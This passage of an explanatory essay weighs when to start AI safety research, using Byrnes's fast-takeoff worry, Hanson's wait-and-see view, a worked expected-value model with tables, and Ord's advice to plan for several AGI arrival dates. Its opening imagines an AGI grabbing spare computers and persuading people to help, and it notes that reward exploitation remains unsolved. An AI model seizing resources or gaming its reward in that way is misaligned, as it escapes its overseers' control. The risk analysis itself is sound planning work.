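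Byrnes adds that besides using spare computers, an AGI could read existing books, write software and persuade people to help. One version of a program might get little out of these resources while the next could use them fully, so he thinks a transition of weeks or months is reasonably likely, though he isn't very confident.

Even a longer warning wouldn't be enough if, as Byrnes fears, making AGI safe took longer than building it. He imagines a decade or two of worsening accidents. After each one, people try fixes that don't work, or that some developers abandon because they make the system less useful. Some countries introduce regulations, while others decide that a more capable AI would understand people better and cause fewer accidents.

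Hanson's plan to deal with problems as they appear is weakest when solutions take a long time to find. Investigators found the cause of the Comet crashes within a year, and engineers knew how to build a stronger fuselage. But AI researchers still can't reliably prevent reward exploitation, ten years after they described it. To decide when to start, we need to know how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will become visible.

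### A worked example

Suppose a safety research programme needs ten years, and AGI has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. If the programme starts now, the chance that it finishes in time is

0.98^10 ≈ 82 per cent.

Because of nearsightedness, suppose that early work keeps only a tenth of the value it would have if researchers already knew the design. Starting now is then worth

0.82 × 0.1 ≈ 8 per cent

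of the full value. The alternative is to wait for a clear sign. If the sign comes three years before AGI, the programme can't finish, and we assume it achieves nothing. If the sign comes twelve years before, the programme finishes and has its full value. Waiting is therefore better if the long warning is more than about 8 per cent likely.

Waiting can meet that condition quite easily, so Hanson has a strong case when research really would lose nine tenths of its value. But the result depends heavily on that assumption. Write *v* for the share of its value that early work keeps and *h* for the yearly chance of AGI. Waiting wins if the chance of the long warning is greater than

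*v* × (1 − *h*)^10.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of finishing if work starts now | Long warning needed if early work keeps 10% of its value | Long warning needed if early work keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9% | 45% |
| 2% | 82% | 8% | 41% |
| 5% | 60% | 6% | 30% |
| 10% | 35% | 3% | 17% |

A long warning becomes less likely as AGI gets more likely. A sign that has not appeared yet can give twelve years' warning only if AGI is at least twelve years away. The probability of that is 78 per cent (0.98^12) if the yearly chance of AGI is 2 per cent, but only 28 per cent if the yearly chance is 10 per cent. This weakens the case for waiting. In the table, waiting seems to become more attractive as AGI gets more likely, because even a ten-year programme that starts today will probably finish too late if AGI is imminent.

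We can correct for this by considering only the cases in which AGI is at least twelve years away. Waiting wins if the long warning comes in more than

*v* × (1 − *h*)^10 / (1 − *h*)^12 = *v*/(1 − *h*)²

of them. If early work keeps half its value, that is 52 per cent when *h* is 2 per cent and 62 per cent when *h* is 10 per cent. The yearly chance of AGI now makes only a modest difference, and in the expected direction. How much value early work keeps matters far more. People who disagree about whether to start a ten-year programme would therefore do better to argue about whether the work depends on the design than about the exact date of AGI.

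Research into how a particular system leaks passwords should wait, because *v* is close to zero until somebody has built the system. For work on who would own cheap machine labour, *v* might be 0.9, and waiting would then make sense only if the long warning came in at least 94 per cent of the possible cases. Research on the safety of language models is in between, because it keeps most of its value if AGI comes from known methods but may keep very little if AGI comes from an unknown idea.

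The length of the programme also matters. A three-year programme could start after either warning and still finish in time, so there would be less reason to start it now. But if people spent three years arguing about whether the sign was real, a twelve-year warning would leave only nine years, and a ten-year programme would not finish in time. So Yudkowsky's argument matters even if clear evidence appears early.

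The assumption that an unfinished programme is worthless favours starting now. If three years of well-aimed work achieved a tenth of the full value, waiting would be better than an early start that kept only a tenth, however unlikely the long warning was. The possibility of a discovery with no warning favours starting now, because people who had waited would have nothing. The example also assumes one policy for the whole programme. In practice, a funder could pay a small group to start the parts least likely to become obsolete, and expand the group if the signs became clearer.

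### Planning for several dates

Ord recommended a mixture of this kind in March 2026. He thinks people shouldn't wait for the uncertainty to go away, because it probably won't until AGI is almost here, and by then responses would have to be hurried and crude. He also thinks people shouldn't all assume that AGI is about to arrive. In his interview with Wiblin, he compares the problem to that of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, since it couldn't build defences in time. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes later.

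Different work suits different dates.

| If AGI arrives | Work that could help in time |
|---|---|
| Within two years | Emergency plans, safety tests of existing systems, secure AI tools for officials |
| In three to ten years | Research on known designs, training specialists, new organisations, books |
| In more than ten years | Major treaties, new research fields, alternatives to current alignment methods, institutions for a world with little human work |

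Long projects are worthwhile more often than people who expect transformative AI soon tend to assume. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much influence. He thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value. It would still be the better choice if it could otherwise do more than twice as much good as the best short project, and Ord thinks some long projects could do 10 or 100 times as much. Ten years ago, Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Hundreds of people now work in it.

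That example succeeded, and Ord may be less likely to remember fields that never grew. Early work also has an advantage because fewer people are working on AI safety now than probably will be later, and his calculation for the book leaves this out. He thinks this advantage can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time after considering AI forecasts.

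People who plan for a later date also have to allow for how much the world may change. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, today's leading companies may have failed, and China may make much better chips. A plan that relies on the goodwill of one current president or company could be useless by then. Mass unemployment might also have made voters willing to support restrictions that seem impossible now.

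Ord thinks people should take the opportunities they have rather than divide their time among all these possibilities. Somebody who can improve safety tests this year should do that, and somebody with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. If AGI arrives before the institution is built, the second person will probably regret the choice, but it could still have been the right one given what they knew. Governments and funders have to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. Ord thinks governments still do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may focus on it too much. He isn't sure about the safety workers, because it is hard to find out what they are all working on.
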